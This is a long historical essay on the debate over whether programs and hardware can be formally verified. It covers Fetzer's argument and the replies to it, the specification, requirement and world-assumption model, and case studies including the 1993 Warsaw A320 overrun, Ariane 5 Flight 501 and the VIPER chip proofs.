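He also borrowed Bishop Berkeley's objection to John Locke, who on the usual reading held that we perceive only our ideas of things. Berkeley replied that we could then never tell whether an idea resembled its object. Similarly, designers who had access only to models could not tell whether they had modelled an aircraft or something else. Since they can tell, they must have some access to the aircraft itself, and may sometimes be able to describe it directly.

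Ladkin weakened the claim for the parts that no proof can reach. If P is what the system must do when its hardware works, one can specify "the hardware has failed, or P". Then, if P turns out false, the owner knows to call a hardware engineer rather than a programmer. Where the system depends on human operators, the claim is that it will behave well if they follow their instructions.

Such claims are easier to prove because they rule out less. Somebody could have specified the Thule system to report that either an attack was under way or something else had come over the horizon. That report would have been true on 5 October but useless to a commander. The jacket comparison does not fit Thule either, because "the jacket is red" stays true whatever the speaker leaves out. The warning system depended on the claim that only missiles produce such echoes, and omitting a single object made that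 claim false.

Ladkin did not dispute this last point. He called requirements "the logical weak point", said no similar device protects a system against mistakes in them, and accepted that missile warning and drug dispensing remain open cases. His reply therefore refutes Smith's claim about all programs, but not Smith's argument about the systems he was worried about.

### The specification as a firewall

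Edsger Dijkstra, the Dutch computer scientist who did much to make programming a mathematical discipline, recognized two questions and wanted to keep them separate. In *Engineering and Software Engineering*, Jackson quotes a 1989 passage in which Dijkstra calls the specification a logical "firewall" between them. The "pleasantness problem" is whether people would like a machine that meets the specification, which they can settle by psychology and experiment. The "correctness problem" is how to design such a machine, which calls for symbol manipulation.

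Michael Jackson, Zave's co-author, replied that software and its problem world are inseparable. His better argument is about physical systems. Parts of a program affect one another through the world as well as inside the computer, so the things outside behave like shared variables. Suppose a second program refills the water heater's tank with cold water whenever the level drops. The two programs exchange no data, but each refill changes the readings the heater's program receives. Jackson also wrote that even a program that prints the first thousand primes needs a programmer who knows what a prime is, but this is a weaker objection because a specification can include the definition.

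Jackson concluded that a formal specification which cleanly separates the software from the problem world is "simply impossible". The water heater shows that this goes too far. Its specification mentions only readings and commands, and a person who knows no physics can prove that the program meets it. But the figure of 80 in the specification came from the world assumptions. If the owner fits a stronger heating element that warms the water by 4 degrees a second, the worst case becomes

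80 + 2 + 4 + 5 = 91

and the water can exceed 90 °C, although the proof about the program is as good as before. Dijkstra's firewall protects the person doing the proof. The person who writes the specification needs to know about the heating element.

Jackson argued more broadly that every engineered device works only in a restricted context. A pendulum clock is no use on a ship, because the ship's movement disturbs the swing. Software is also restricted in this way, but its context is harder to see.

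### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment, killing two of the 70 people on board. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), from Poland's Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, reconstructs the landing second by second.

Besides its wheel brakes, the A320 has *ground spoilers*, wing panels that reduce lift and so press the wheels onto the runway, and *thrust reversers*, which direct engine thrust forwards. Deploying either in the air could be disastrous, so the aircraft's control logic keeps both locked until certain "on ground" conditions hold. The investigators listed the exact conditions, but the requirement and the world assumptions in the table are a reconstruction.

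| Part | In the A320 |
|---|---|
| R, requirement | Spoilers and reversers stay locked in flight and work promptly after landing. |
| S, specification | Selected spoilers extend if both main legs carry enough weight to compress their shock absorbers (at least 6,300 kg each), or if the wheels on both turn faster than 72 knots. Selected reversers deploy only if both shock absorbers are compressed. |
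| W, world assumptions | Soon after an aircraft lands, its weight compresses both shock absorbers. In flight neither "on ground" condition holds. |

Air traffic control had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change of wind, and they added 20 knots to their approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed this if the runway was long enough. A storm front was passing, and the tailwind was 18 knots at touchdown, against a limit of 10. The pilot banked right to counter the crosswind, so the right landing gear touched first, 770 metres along a runway of 2,800. The left landing gear touched 9 seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then, the wings held up too much of the aircraft's weight. Spoilers would have shifted that weight onto the wheels, but the logic kept them locked until enough weight was on the wheels, and the crew could not override it. The wheel brakes took about another 4 seconds to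 act.

The false assumption is that an aircraft on the runway soon rests on both main legs. The A320 covered 755 metres in those 9 seconds. The Main Commission calculated that, at its average deceleration, the aircraft would have needed about 310 metres more runway to stop. Earlier braking might well have saved it, though it is hard to say how well the brakes would have worked on so much water.

A proof that the program met its specification would have changed nothing, because the spoilers and reversers did what the specification required. Trying to derive the requirement might have helped more, because somebody would have had to write down the assumption about the two legs, and a pilot reading it might have pointed out that one leg often touches first in a crosswind. Even then, the designers could not have learned from a proof how long the other leg might take to touch down. Looser conditions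 would also have made it easier for the spoilers and reversers to operate in the air. The investigators recommended that Airbus study an emergency override.

They mostly blamed the crew, who could still have abandoned the landing, but said that the design "also affected" the crew's actions. RVS, Ladkin's research group, reports that a formal causal analysis by Ladkin and Michael Höhl found causal factors that appear in the body of the official report but not in its list of causes. The crew also had a wrong model, because the bounce of the right leg gave them the impression that both legs were down. This fits Smith's view that people are no better placed than computers in this respect.

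### Ariane 5, 1996

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) describes the investigators' findings. The rocket carried two identical units, one active and one in reserve, that measured its orientation and movement. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine aligned the unit before launch and, because of an Ariane 4 requirement, kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, although its results were no longer meaningful.

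The routine calculated horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity, and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can hold values up to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value became too large to convert. The reserve unit stopped, and the active unit stopped a fraction of a second later for the same reason. The main computer then processed diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

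| Part | In Ariane 5 |
|---|---|
| R, requirement | The rocket has correct attitude data throughout its powered flight. |
| S, specification | The unit calculates attitude from its sensors. After any software exception (an error signal such as the one for a number that does not fit), it reports the failure, stores the details and shuts down its processor. |
| W, world assumptions | Horizontal velocity stays within Ariane 4's range while the alignment routine runs. Exceptions come from random hardware faults, so the other unit still works. |

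Both assumptions about the world were false, though the one about velocity had been sound for Ariane 4. Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they judged these values to be physically limited or well within a safe margin, and wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80 percent. The project partners then agreed not to include Ariane 5's trajectory in the unit's specification.

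Whether a proof would have helped depends on the theorem. A proof that the unit shuts down after an exception would have succeeded without saving the rocket. A Hoare triple stating that the conversion gives the right integer could also have been true, since a triple covers only runs that finish, and this run stopped. A proof that no exception can occur would have been far more useful, because it needs a premise that limits horizontal bias, and the inherited assumption would therefore have been an explicit precondition. The Inquiry Board found that the volume of project documentation had in effect hidden this assumption from outside reviewers, and it thought that a declared list of the unit's limitations would have exposed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. Even with the assumption written down, someone would still have had to check it against that trajectory.

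A good test would also have caught the error. In their simulations of the whole flight, the engineers replaced the two units with software that imitated them, so the faulty routine never ran. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the recorded trajectory and reproduced the failure. The engineers already had Ariane 5's predicted trajectory, which was a much better model of the flight than the inherited one, although Smith was right that a simulated trajectory is only another model.

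### Leveson's claim about requirements

Nancy Leveson, who studies the safety of engineered systems at MIT, wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements" in *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?*, a February 2020 column in Communications of the ACM quoted by the blogger egdaylight. She added that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent, which is Smith's conclusion in nearly his own words. She also wrote that no complete *discrete* mathematical models of complex physical systems exist, but that does not rule out the continuous models of motion that some verification researchers use.

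The Warsaw accident fits Leveson's claim well, and so does the moon alarm, although it did no physical harm. Jackson agrees that most failures in software development probably have causes other than a program's failure to meet its formal specification. The editors of a National Academies report complained in a letter to Communications of the ACM that Leveson had wrongly attributed a proposal to them, but said their report supported her arguments.

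None of this establishes "virtually all", which would require a count of accidents and a rule for classifying their causes. Classifying them is difficult. The Ariane board blamed "specification and design errors in the software", and the unprotected conversion could count as either. If "the program shall not overflow" always counts as an unstated requirement, every coding error becomes a mistake in the requirements, and the claim is true by definition. On a narrower reading, the claim has clear exceptions. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, which Jackson attributes to software defects, citing Leveson's own 1993 work.

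Accident reports are also a biased sample. Makers of aircraft and rockets test their code heavily, and the errors they find and fix never cause an accident. If unsafe requirements account for most of the accidents that remain, part of the reason may be that checking code against its specification works.

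## 1988 to 1989: Fetzer's argument that physical machines cannot be verified

James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota in Duluth, agreed with De Millo, Lipton and Perlis that program verification could not succeed, but thought they had given the wrong reason. He gave his own in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, published in September 1988. Smith had worried that a model leaves out parts of the world around the computer, such as the moon. Fetzer's argument is about the computer itself, and it applies even to a program that only divides 17 by 5, because a physical machine has to do the dividing.

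The paper annoyed many people. *Can Programs Be Verified?* (Rapaport, 2012), a bibliography of the dispute, lists 14 letters about the paper that Communications of the ACM printed in 1989, along with an invited comment and Fetzer's replies. Barwise then explained the dispute to mathematicians in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), and John McCarthy wrote a reply that he left in draft.

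### From algorithms to running programs

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An algorithm is an abstract structure, and no machine can execute it as it stands.
2. People can prove things about abstract structures conclusively.
3. A program that runs is part of a physical machine and causes things to happen there.
4. People can learn what a physical system will do only from experience, which never gives certainty.
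5. Therefore no proof can guarantee how a running program will perform.

Fetzer distinguished "absolute" from "relative" verification. An absolute verification is conclusive because it depends only on definitions, axioms and rules of inference. A relative verification also depends on premises about how physical things behave, so it is only as strong as the evidence for those premises.

Hoare's division program shows the difference. The laws of arithmetic are enough to prove that dividing 17 by 5 through repeated subtraction gives a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 2. Whether a particular computer displays those numbers also depends on its circuits, memory and power supply. The remainder 2 is 10 in binary, so if a memory cell loses the 1, the computer displays a remainder of 0, even though the proof is still correct.

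In his abstract, Fetzer wrote that the success of verification as a generally applicable and completely reliable way to guarantee performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". Readers tended to remember that phrase and forget the words "completely reliable". If a guarantee has to be certain, the argument is valid and its premises are hard to deny. Most of the replies addressed a separate question, whether a proof that falls short of certainty is still worth having.

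### Proofs and sketches of proofs

Fetzer thought the 1979 critics had misunderstood what a proof is. He used the logicians' definition, in which a proof is a sequence of formulas, each either given or derived from earlier ones by fixed rules. Mathematicians rarely publish such proofs. They publish what Fetzer called "proof sketches", and use the social process that De Millo and colleagues admired to find out whether a formal proof underlies a sketch. On this view, a program proof that nobody reads can still be a genuine proof, so a lack of readers cannot be the fundamental problem with verification.

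Barwise replied that the logicians' definition is only a mathematical model of proof. People proved theorems for thousands of years before anyone wrote down formal rules of proof, and nearly all mathematicians still give correct proofs without knowing the rules of any formal system. For example, a mathematician may prove one case and remark that the others follow by symmetry. This is good reasoning, but Barwise knew of no formal system with a general rule for it.

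Barwise called the mistake of treating a model as the thing it models the *Fallacy of Identification*. He thought Fetzer had carefully avoided it with computers but committed it with proofs. The criticism is sound, but it makes little difference to machine-checked program proofs, which are formal proofs in exactly the sense Fetzer meant.

### Whether anyone had promised certainty

In the angriest letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven colleagues (1989) called Fetzer's paper "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They accused him of attacking a straw man, since he had not cited anyone who claimed that a proof absolutely guarantees what the hardware will do. They added that he seemed unaware of work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware, and that his argument would count equally against most of theoretical computer science.

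The verification literature supports them on the first point. Charles Martin, who used formal methods, argued with Fetzer on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. He found two examples in books within reach of his desk. Donald Good, one of the ten, wrote in 1985 that the mathematical approach "offers no absolutes", because specifications, unproved lemmas, compilers and hardware could all be wrong. A 1982 textbook by Berg and colleagues explained that people can prove a program correct only for an abstract machine, and must then trust that the hardware implements that machine properly.

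Fetzer answered that he was attacking a position Hoare actually held, not a straw man. There is evidence for this. *Mathematical checking of programs (quoting Tony Hoare)*, a message by henry (1986) to an online digest on computer risks, quotes Hoare as calling proof "technically, a completely reliable method of ensuring the correctness of programs", though the same sentence qualifies how effective the method could be in practice. Martin himself reported that Hoare had said in print that a proved program needs no tests, a claim Martin called folly.

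But Hoare had made qualifications that Fetzer left out. In a letter printed with a reply by Barwise, the MIT mathematician Richard Dudley pointed to a 1986 passage in which Hoare calls computers "mathematical machines" but then, after an emphatic "HOWEVER", admits that all the actual evidence is against these principles. Dudley also noticed that Barwise had dropped the words "in any given environment" from Hoare's famous 1969 sentence. Barwise admitted the mistake. He had copied the quotation from Fetzer's paper without checking it, and Fetzer told him that an ellipsis in earlier versions had somehow disappeared.

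Fetzer was therefore attacking a claim that people had actually made, but the field's own books already admitted his conclusion. His paper did not make this clear, and some readers thought it proved much more. In a Usenet discussion in January 1990, after Decot (1990) complained that theorem provers were slow and expensive, another participant cited Fetzer and doubted that anyone could write a program prover at all. Fetzer's argument does not imply this, and several such provers already existed.

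In response to the remaining charges, Fetzer conceded that his remark about assembly language, the notation closest to machine instructions, "may be literally false", because people can verify assembly programs too. He denied having called verification useless, and wrote that he meant nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance. He also replied that compilers and hardware are physical things as well, so proofs about them are also relative.

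The ten had also attacked the journal for publishing the paper. Its editor in chief, Peter Denning, replied that four well-known computer scientists had reviewed it and that Fetzer had revised it four times. (One of the ten was Nancy Leveson, who three decades later reached much the same conclusion as Smith.)

### A gap the size of a logic gate

William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young gave a calmer and stronger reply. They pointed out that a proof about a program can be extended down to the processor, and from there to its logic gates. The only physical premise left is that the gates behave like the simple functions in the model. An AND gate, for instance, should output 1 exactly when both its inputs are 1. They admitted that physical gates do not always behave this way, but thought the difference too small to matter. They argued that anyone who denied that an AND gate corresponds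 to its function would have to deny that physics can describe anything. In their view, verification was a science that aimed at highly accurate predictions and had never needed certainty.

Fetzer accepted their summary of his argument as reasonable, provided that the field did believe its opening premise, that verification is meant to guarantee performance. In *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position* (1990), a post from his philosophy department's Usenet account, he made fun of a similar claim by J Strother Moore, a leading figure in verification. Moore had written that in a verified system "if the gates behave as formally modeled, then the system behaves as specified". Fetzer remarked that this should be welcome news to sports car manufacturers and cruise missile commanders. Martin thought Moore's statement was a tautology, since any engine will behave as predicted if its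 parts behave as modelled.

Both men undervalued it. The statement is a tautology only if the prediction correctly follows from the models of the parts, and designers often get that wrong. For a processor with many thousands of gates, it takes a long proof to show that the gates together produce the specified behaviour, and the result is worth having.

Bevier, Smith and Young were also too quick because a tiny gap at each gate may not be tiny for the whole machine. A processor with a million gates running at 10 million cycles a second performs up to 10^13 gate operations each second. If a gate went wrong only once in 10^15 operations, the processor would still make an error about every 100 seconds. Real gates are far more reliable than this, but engineers know that from measurements, as they must according to premise 4. Fetzer (1991), in *Philosophical aspects of program verification*, cites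 a New York Times report that Intel's best chip was flawed. This example supports both sides, because a proof down to the gates might have found the flaw if it was in the design.

### Evidence rather than explanation

The journal invited John Dobson and Brian Randell to put the dispute in perspective. They blamed the verifiers for overselling their work. They also accused Fetzer of confusing the reasons why something is so with the reasons people have for believing it. A falling barometer is a good reason to expect rain, but it does not cause the rain and is sometimes wrong. Likewise, a correctness proof is evidence that a program will run correctly, but nobody should expect it to account for everything that makes the program do so. The proof shows that certain kinds of error are impossible. Dobson and Randell wrote that one can never prove the hypothesis that the program will execute correctly,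 only falsify it.

This reply does not refute Fetzer's conclusion but makes it much less alarming. Fetzer gladly quoted the reply and took its title, which contrasts the "public image" of verification with its "private reality", as confirmation that the field had promised more than it could deliver.

### Barwise on applied mathematics

Barwise thought the verifiers had conceded too much when they called their subject a science and stopped claiming it was mathematics. People routinely apply mathematics to physical things, either by stating axioms that are roughly true of the world and deducing consequences, as in geometry, or by building a mathematical model and proving theorems about it. The result depends on the axioms being true or the model fitting. People usually can't prove this mathematically, but they can have very good reasons to believe it.

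So if Fetzer's argument counts against verification, it counts equally against predicting a planet's orbit. To show that computers are a special case, Fetzer would need to identify something that makes them unusually hard to model. The only such feature Barwise could find was that programs have a causal role in computation. He answered that this role belongs to the copy of a program stored in a particular machine, while the proof is about the program as an abstract text. Barwise judged the models used in program proofs to be better than most models in applied mathematics, because people design computers and know in detail how a stored program drives one.

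Barwise was much less confident about the rest of the system. A proof of *program correctness* shows that a program carries out an intended algorithm. *Computer system correctness* means that the machine does the intended job in the real world, so reasoning about it also requires a model of the machine's surroundings and users. Barwise asked who "really gives a damn" that a program computes its algorithm correctly if the algorithm is the wrong one. He wrote that modelling a computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling users and their surroundings, which might have to cover what a user believes about the program, what she wants and whether she can handle a mouse quickly.

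Barwise drew on Smith here, and his distinction shows where the danger lies better than the gate argument does. He noted that many faults in released programs come from situations nobody anticipated. People can revise the model after most such surprises, but he warned that after one in a missile defence system, they might not be alive to do so.

### Three attempts at refutation

Peter Ladkin, who had criticized Smith for generalizing too far, thought he could refute Fetzer in a few lines. In *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) argues that verification always compares a program with a specification. Some specifications are true whatever happens, such as "the heater is on or it is not on". Every program on every physical machine meets such a specification, and the proof takes one step. Ladkin concludes that verification is possible and that Fetzer went wrong by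 ignoring specifications.

This refutes the claim that no proof can establish anything about a running program. But the specification permits all behaviour, including boiling the tank, so the proof gives the owner no guarantee of performance. If the specification requires the heater to switch off within a second, the proof again needs premises about the hardware.

Hähnle, in *Program and Code* (2022), uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what a machine executes. He argues that "Fetzer's fallacy" is to conclude that nobody can verify programs because nobody can verify code. The dispute is largely about words, because Hähnle's "program" is close to what Fetzer called an algorithm, and Fetzer agreed that people can prove things about algorithms. Hähnle also agrees with Fetzer that code is contingent. More usefully, he argues that the step from program to code is automatic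 and very reliable, so a proof about the program is good evidence about the code.

Hähnle gives an example in which the people doing the proof create the gap by choice. Integers in the programming language Java run only up to 2^31 − 1, and larger results wrap round to negative numbers. Many verification tools let users reason with unlimited integers instead, because the proofs are simpler. In such a proof 2 × 2^30 is 2^31, but a running Java program gets −2^31. Whether this matters depends on what the program is for, and Hähnle concedes that Fetzer's criticism applies if no context is stated.

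In 2015 the logician Selmer Bringsjord argued that Fetzer's position refutes itself. He credited Fetzer with the insight that unreliable physical causes affect verification, however mathematical it looks. But he compared Fetzer to a person who uses modus tollens to argue that modus tollens is invalid. (Modus tollens is the rule that lets one infer "not A" from "if A then B" and "not B".)

The comparison is unfair because Fetzer did not reject any form of reasoning that his own argument needs. In *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), another post from the philosophy department's account, he wrote that program verification always requires deductive reasoning. He doubted the physical premises, as an engineer might doubt the data about the steel in a bridge calculation without doubting the arithmetic.

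Bringsjord's charge is stronger when applied to the people who check arguments. Fetzer's readers follow his argument with brains, which are physical and sometimes fail. If that kind of fallibility made verification impossible, nobody could verify his argument either. This is a good objection to the idea that mathematicians have certainty while computer users have only probability, since a tired mathematician can make mistakes in a long proof. But the charge fails because Fetzer concluded only that proofs about machines fall short of certainty, so he can admit that he might be mistaken and still be right. He would refute himself if he held that anything short of certainty is worthless, but he had told the ten researchers that he did not.

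### McCarthy's two kinds of specification

In the late 1950s McCarthy proposed the founding idea of logic-based AI, that a machine could decide what to do by deduction from sentences about its situation. He was also one of the first to call for program proofs. In his draft of September 1989, he complained that neither Fetzer nor the 1979 critics had looked closely at the verification literature. He thought such papers were entertaining in the way it would have been entertaining to prove that the Wright brothers' aeroplane was a toy because aeroplanes still could not cross the Atlantic 30 years later.

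The lasting part of the draft is a distinction he took from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who noticed that people do things by speaking, such as promising or commanding. Ordering a soldier to halt is an *illocutionary* act, which depends on what the speaker says, while getting the soldier to halt is a *perlocutionary* act, which depends on the effect. If the soldier is deaf, the officer may give the order without getting him to halt.

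McCarthy divided specifications in the same way. An illocutionary specification relates a program's inputs, outputs and internal data about the situation, while a perlocutionary specification describes what happens in the world as a result. These correspond closely to S and R in the reference model, and McCarthy described them three years before the first of Zave and Jackson's papers.

McCarthy's airport program can detect landing requests, whether the runway is clear, whether one aircraft is too close to the one ahead, and whether a pilot has properly acknowledged an instruction. One illocutionary requirement is that the program clears an aircraft to land only after receiving the signal that the previous one is off the runway. A programmer can prove that the program meets this requirement from its text and the rules of the programming language.

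The perlocutionary specification is that the aeroplanes land safely. McCarthy listed five assumptions behind it. The table adds an example of how each could be false even if the program's outputs were correct.

| Assumption | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The sensors correctly detect where the aircraft are. | A sensor reports the runway clear while a small aeroplane is still on it. |
| The communications work. | Through interference, the wrong pilot takes a landing clearance as his. |
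| The pilots obey. | A pilot lands without waiting for clearance. |
| The aircraft work properly. | The brakes fail, and an aircraft runs into the one ahead. |
| No aircraft is outside the system. | A pilot who never contacted the tower lands on the same runway. |

The last assumption resembles the one that failed at Thule, where the designers had not allowed for the moon. The program receives no input about an aircraft that never joined the system.

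To prove anything about safety, somebody has to replace these assumptions with a definite theory. Suppose the program tells a pilot to slow down as soon as the gap to the aircraft ahead shrinks to 5,000 metres. The theory might state that the aircraft ahead keeps a steady speed, that the one behind gains on it by at most 10 metres a second, that the pilot reacts within 10 seconds, and that his aircraft then loses half a metre per second of speed every second. Before the pilot reacts, the gap can shrink by 10 × 10 = 100 metres. The difference in speed then takes 20 seconds to fall from 10 to 0. It averages 5 metres a second, which costs another 100 metres:

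5,000 − 100 − 100 = 4,800

In this theory, we can prove that the gap never falls below 4,800 metres. If the pilot takes a minute to react, the gap can shrink to 4,300 metres, and if he never hears the instruction, there is no lower limit. The program can detect that he has not acknowledged the instruction and repeat it, but he could acknowledge it without slowing down.

McCarthy held that safe landing is a mathematical question only within a theory of this kind. On this view, program verification is "just another branch of applied mathematics" and has the same philosophical problems, "real or fake", as the other branches. Barwise published the same view that month.

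McCarthy put the program's internal data on the illocutionary side. A programmer can prove that the airport program never clears a landing while its own records show the runway occupied, but whether those records match the runway depends on the sensors. The knowledge base of a logic-based agent, the kind of AI McCarthy founded, consists of records like these, so a proof that the agent always acts according to its knowledge base is an illocutionary result.

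### Proof without testing

Lawrence Paulson had been in the dispute from the start. According to Rapaport's bibliography, he signed one of the 1989 letters with Avra Cohn and Michael Gordon, and Cohn soon published her own warning about exaggerated claims for a verified chip. In 2025 Paulson, in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, returned to the subject. Theorems in physics are about mathematical models too, he points out, and E = mc² still has dramatic consequences. Fetzer's argument, he concludes, is valid only against a person who claims that verification lets people abandon testing altogether. (Paulson and Ladkin both mention Fetzer's later notoriety as a conspiracy theorist, which has no bearing on the argument of 1988.)

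Some prominent researchers did want proof to replace testing. McCarthy's draft describes the goal of verification as eliminating "testing the program on cases", and Martin had found a similar statement in Hoare. Paulson's restriction is also a little too narrow, because a company could test its product thoroughly and still mislead customers by telling them that a proof guaranteed how it would behave.

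Fetzer thought that more dangerous systems needed more testing. He was willing to rely on a proof alone for a Nintendo game, but not for a radiotherapy machine. Martin doubted that a proof was enough even for the game, since it could not show that the game was fun to play.

Testing, however, has the same weakness that Fetzer found in proof, and it also covers only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Paulson compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it, which a test drive would not reveal. Even a routine that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible input pairs, and testing a billion of them every second would take about 585 years. A proof covers every pair but applies only to a model of the machine, while tests run on the real one, so each method can find errors that the other misses.

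### What both sides conceded

By February 1990 Fetzer had divided his position into theses that people could accept or reject separately. He held that formal proofs provide relative, inconclusive evidence of program performance, not an absolute, conclusive guarantee. He accepted proof as one of several ways to assess reliability, but denied that it should be the only or even the principal one. He also insisted that he had always allowed for verification as a branch of applied mathematics. After trading insults with him for a month, Martin replied that he could disagree with "effectively none of it". At a debate earlier that year, Mark Ardis and David Gries, two of the ten who had called the paper dangerous, had also declined to defend the thesis that proof should be the principal method.

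In the discussion that followed Fetzer's restatement, Ralph Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, still objected to the word "inconclusive". He wrote that nothing gives an absolute guarantee, and that testing certainly does not. But he argued that the word suggests people can conclude nothing from a proof, when they can conclude that the program has no "dumb coding errors".

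He illustrated this with the fatal radiotherapy accidents, which he believed had happened because an operator entered too large a number. He would have written a single subroutine to turn on the power, with a check that the requested power was below a safe limit. Everyone would then *know* that the program could never request a fatal amount of power, unless the computer's comparison operation broke.

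Nancy Leveson, who had been an expert witness in two lawsuits over the accidents, corrected Johnson within the hour. The machine had released the right amount of radiation, but without the filter that should have reduced it before it reached the patient. Johnson could have proved his property, and it would have been true of the machine on the day of each accident. But it protected patients only if the filter was in place, and he had not thought to state that condition.

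## Proofs about hardware, from the VIPER chip to faults below the model

When Bevier, Smith and Young argued that a proof could extend to a processor's logic gates, a company was already selling a British military chip and claiming that such a proof existed for it.

VIPER was a 32-bit microprocessor for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. Its designers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence research station, kept it simple so that people could reason about it. It had few instructions and no ordinary interrupts, and it stopped when it detected an error, such as memory failing to respond in time. In promotional material from December 1987, Charter Technologies, soon to be the commercial licensee, advertised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". In April 1988 a defence minister told Parliament that he expected VIPER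 to be used in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988).

### Four descriptions of one chip

RSRE planned to describe VIPER at four levels and prove that each agreed with the next. The top level is a function that takes the contents of memory and the programmer-visible registers and returns their contents after one instruction. The major-state level divides an instruction into phases, such as fetching it and reading memory. The block level describes units such as the arithmetic-logic unit (ALU) and how they connect. The gate level is the circuit design.

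Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge did the machine-checked part of the work under contract to RSRE. NASA later commissioned an independent review, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), which traced every link between the levels.

| Link | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major states | Cohn completed a proof in the proof assistant HOL. | Proved |
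| Top level to blocks | Cohn derived what each instruction does in the block model, but did not show that this matches the top level. | Partly proved |
| Blocks to gates | RSRE simulated the circuits on more than 6,000 input patterns. | Not proved |
| Gates to the physical chip | Engineers tested chips. | Outside the reach of proof |

RSRE had already linked the top two levels in a proof by hand, but Cohn found an error in the major-state description that invalidated it. In that description, VIPER checked for illegal instructions by looking at the previous instruction instead of the one it had just fetched. *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* (Cohn, 1987) presents the machine proof of this link, which took six months and more than a million elementary inferences. Both levels use the same expression for the ALU, so the proof does not check whether that expression is correct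 and would have succeeded even if it described a faulty ALU.

The blocks contain the arithmetic, but RSRE had specified them partly in a drawing. Cohn had to turn it into logic, sometimes guessing the connections from matching names. In her first attempt she swapped two lines. She deduced plausible results from the faulty description and noticed the error only later, during an unsystematic inspection.

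After several million more inferences she knew what each instruction did in the block model. She still had to prove that these results equalled those at the top level. For addition, the top level keeps the lowest 32 bits of a 34-bit result, while the block level keeps the lowest 32 bits of a 33-bit result. The two agree because carries move only to the left, so the extra bits cannot affect the lowest 32. Other cases were much less clear. The project had limited resources and no library of theorems about strings of bits, so the proof stopped there. RSRE's designers read through the results and found no obvious errors.

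RSRE checked the gates with a method it called intelligent exhaustion. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so a simulator can mark the other input "unknown" and cover two cases in one run. The three patterns (0, unknown), (1, 0) and (1, 1) cover all four cases. If the patterns demonstrably cover every case, the simulation is as good as a proof. Brock and Hunt found that nobody had demonstrated this for VIPER's patterns.

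The method also works badly for addition, because the number of patterns needed to check the final carry grows roughly as 2^(n+2) for n bits, from 64 patterns for 4 bits to about 17 billion for 32. RSRE therefore checked the ALU in eight 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the ALU as a whole.

Brock and Hunt concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified". They compared it throughout with the FM8502, a processor from Hunt's own research, so they had some stake in the comparison. But Cohn, who worked on the project, had already reached a similar conclusion. The proofs about the FM8502 used one logic from the gates up to a programming language, so the gaps in VIPER's verification were avoidable.

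### What the finished proof would have covered

Even a complete chain of proofs would not have covered some of the features that made VIPER attractive for dangerous jobs. The top-level specification leaves out external events, such as resetting the chip or stopping it when memory fails to respond. Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) points out that VIPER could behave wrongly on a reset even if all the proofs about it were complete, because her proofs assumed that no reset occurred. An advertisement can easily omit such an assumption, even though a formal theorem includes it as a condition.

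The specification also does not define what its arithmetic means. It defines an operation on strings of 32 bits, but Brock and Hunt observed that nobody had proved that this operation adds signed whole numbers. A programmer trying to prove that a VIPER program correctly adds −3 and 5 would have no definition connecting the bits to those numbers.

Like Fetzer, Cohn held that nobody can prove anything about a physical chip. VIPER gave her a more practical reason for caution, because manufacturers were already building the chips when her work on the major-state level began, and seemed to be using different design documents. The errors she found were in the descriptions but not in the chips, so even a flawless description would have been weak evidence for a flawless chip. She wanted anyone who called a device "verified" to state how detailed the models were and what the proof assumed.

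### Charter Technologies and the meaning of "proof"

Customers had relied on the stronger claim. Teknis, an Australian company, was building a signalling and level-crossing system around VIPER for an A$12 million railway project. In July 1990 it threatened to sue the Ministry for misrepresentation, according to a Computer Weekly article that Windley (1990) forwarded in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. RSRE had received Cohn's critical report in May 1988, but Charter claimed not to have seen her findings until mid-1989. The article also reported that John Cullyer, who had written the top-level specification, agreed with the NASA review.

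Charter then took the Ministry to court in 1991. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh who followed the case, argued in *The fangs of the VIPER* (1991) that the dispute showed a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. In *Proof and the computer* (1996), he distinguished two conceptions of proof: formal proof, which has the authority of logic, and rigorous argument, which has the authority of mathematics. Cohn used "verification" to mean formal proof. The Ministry might have defended RSRE's combination of simulation and reasoning as a rigorous argument, but the lack of a demonstration that the patterns covered every case would have been a weakness by that standard too.

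In May 1991 a defence minister told Parliament that theoreticians disagreed about whether VIPER was "proved", but that it was the best design available for safety-critical work and nobody had found an error in it. He also said that none of the Ministry's own safety-critical systems used it (Hansard, 1991). The critics' complaint was that the advertised proof did not exist, and he was right that they had not shown the chip to be faulty.

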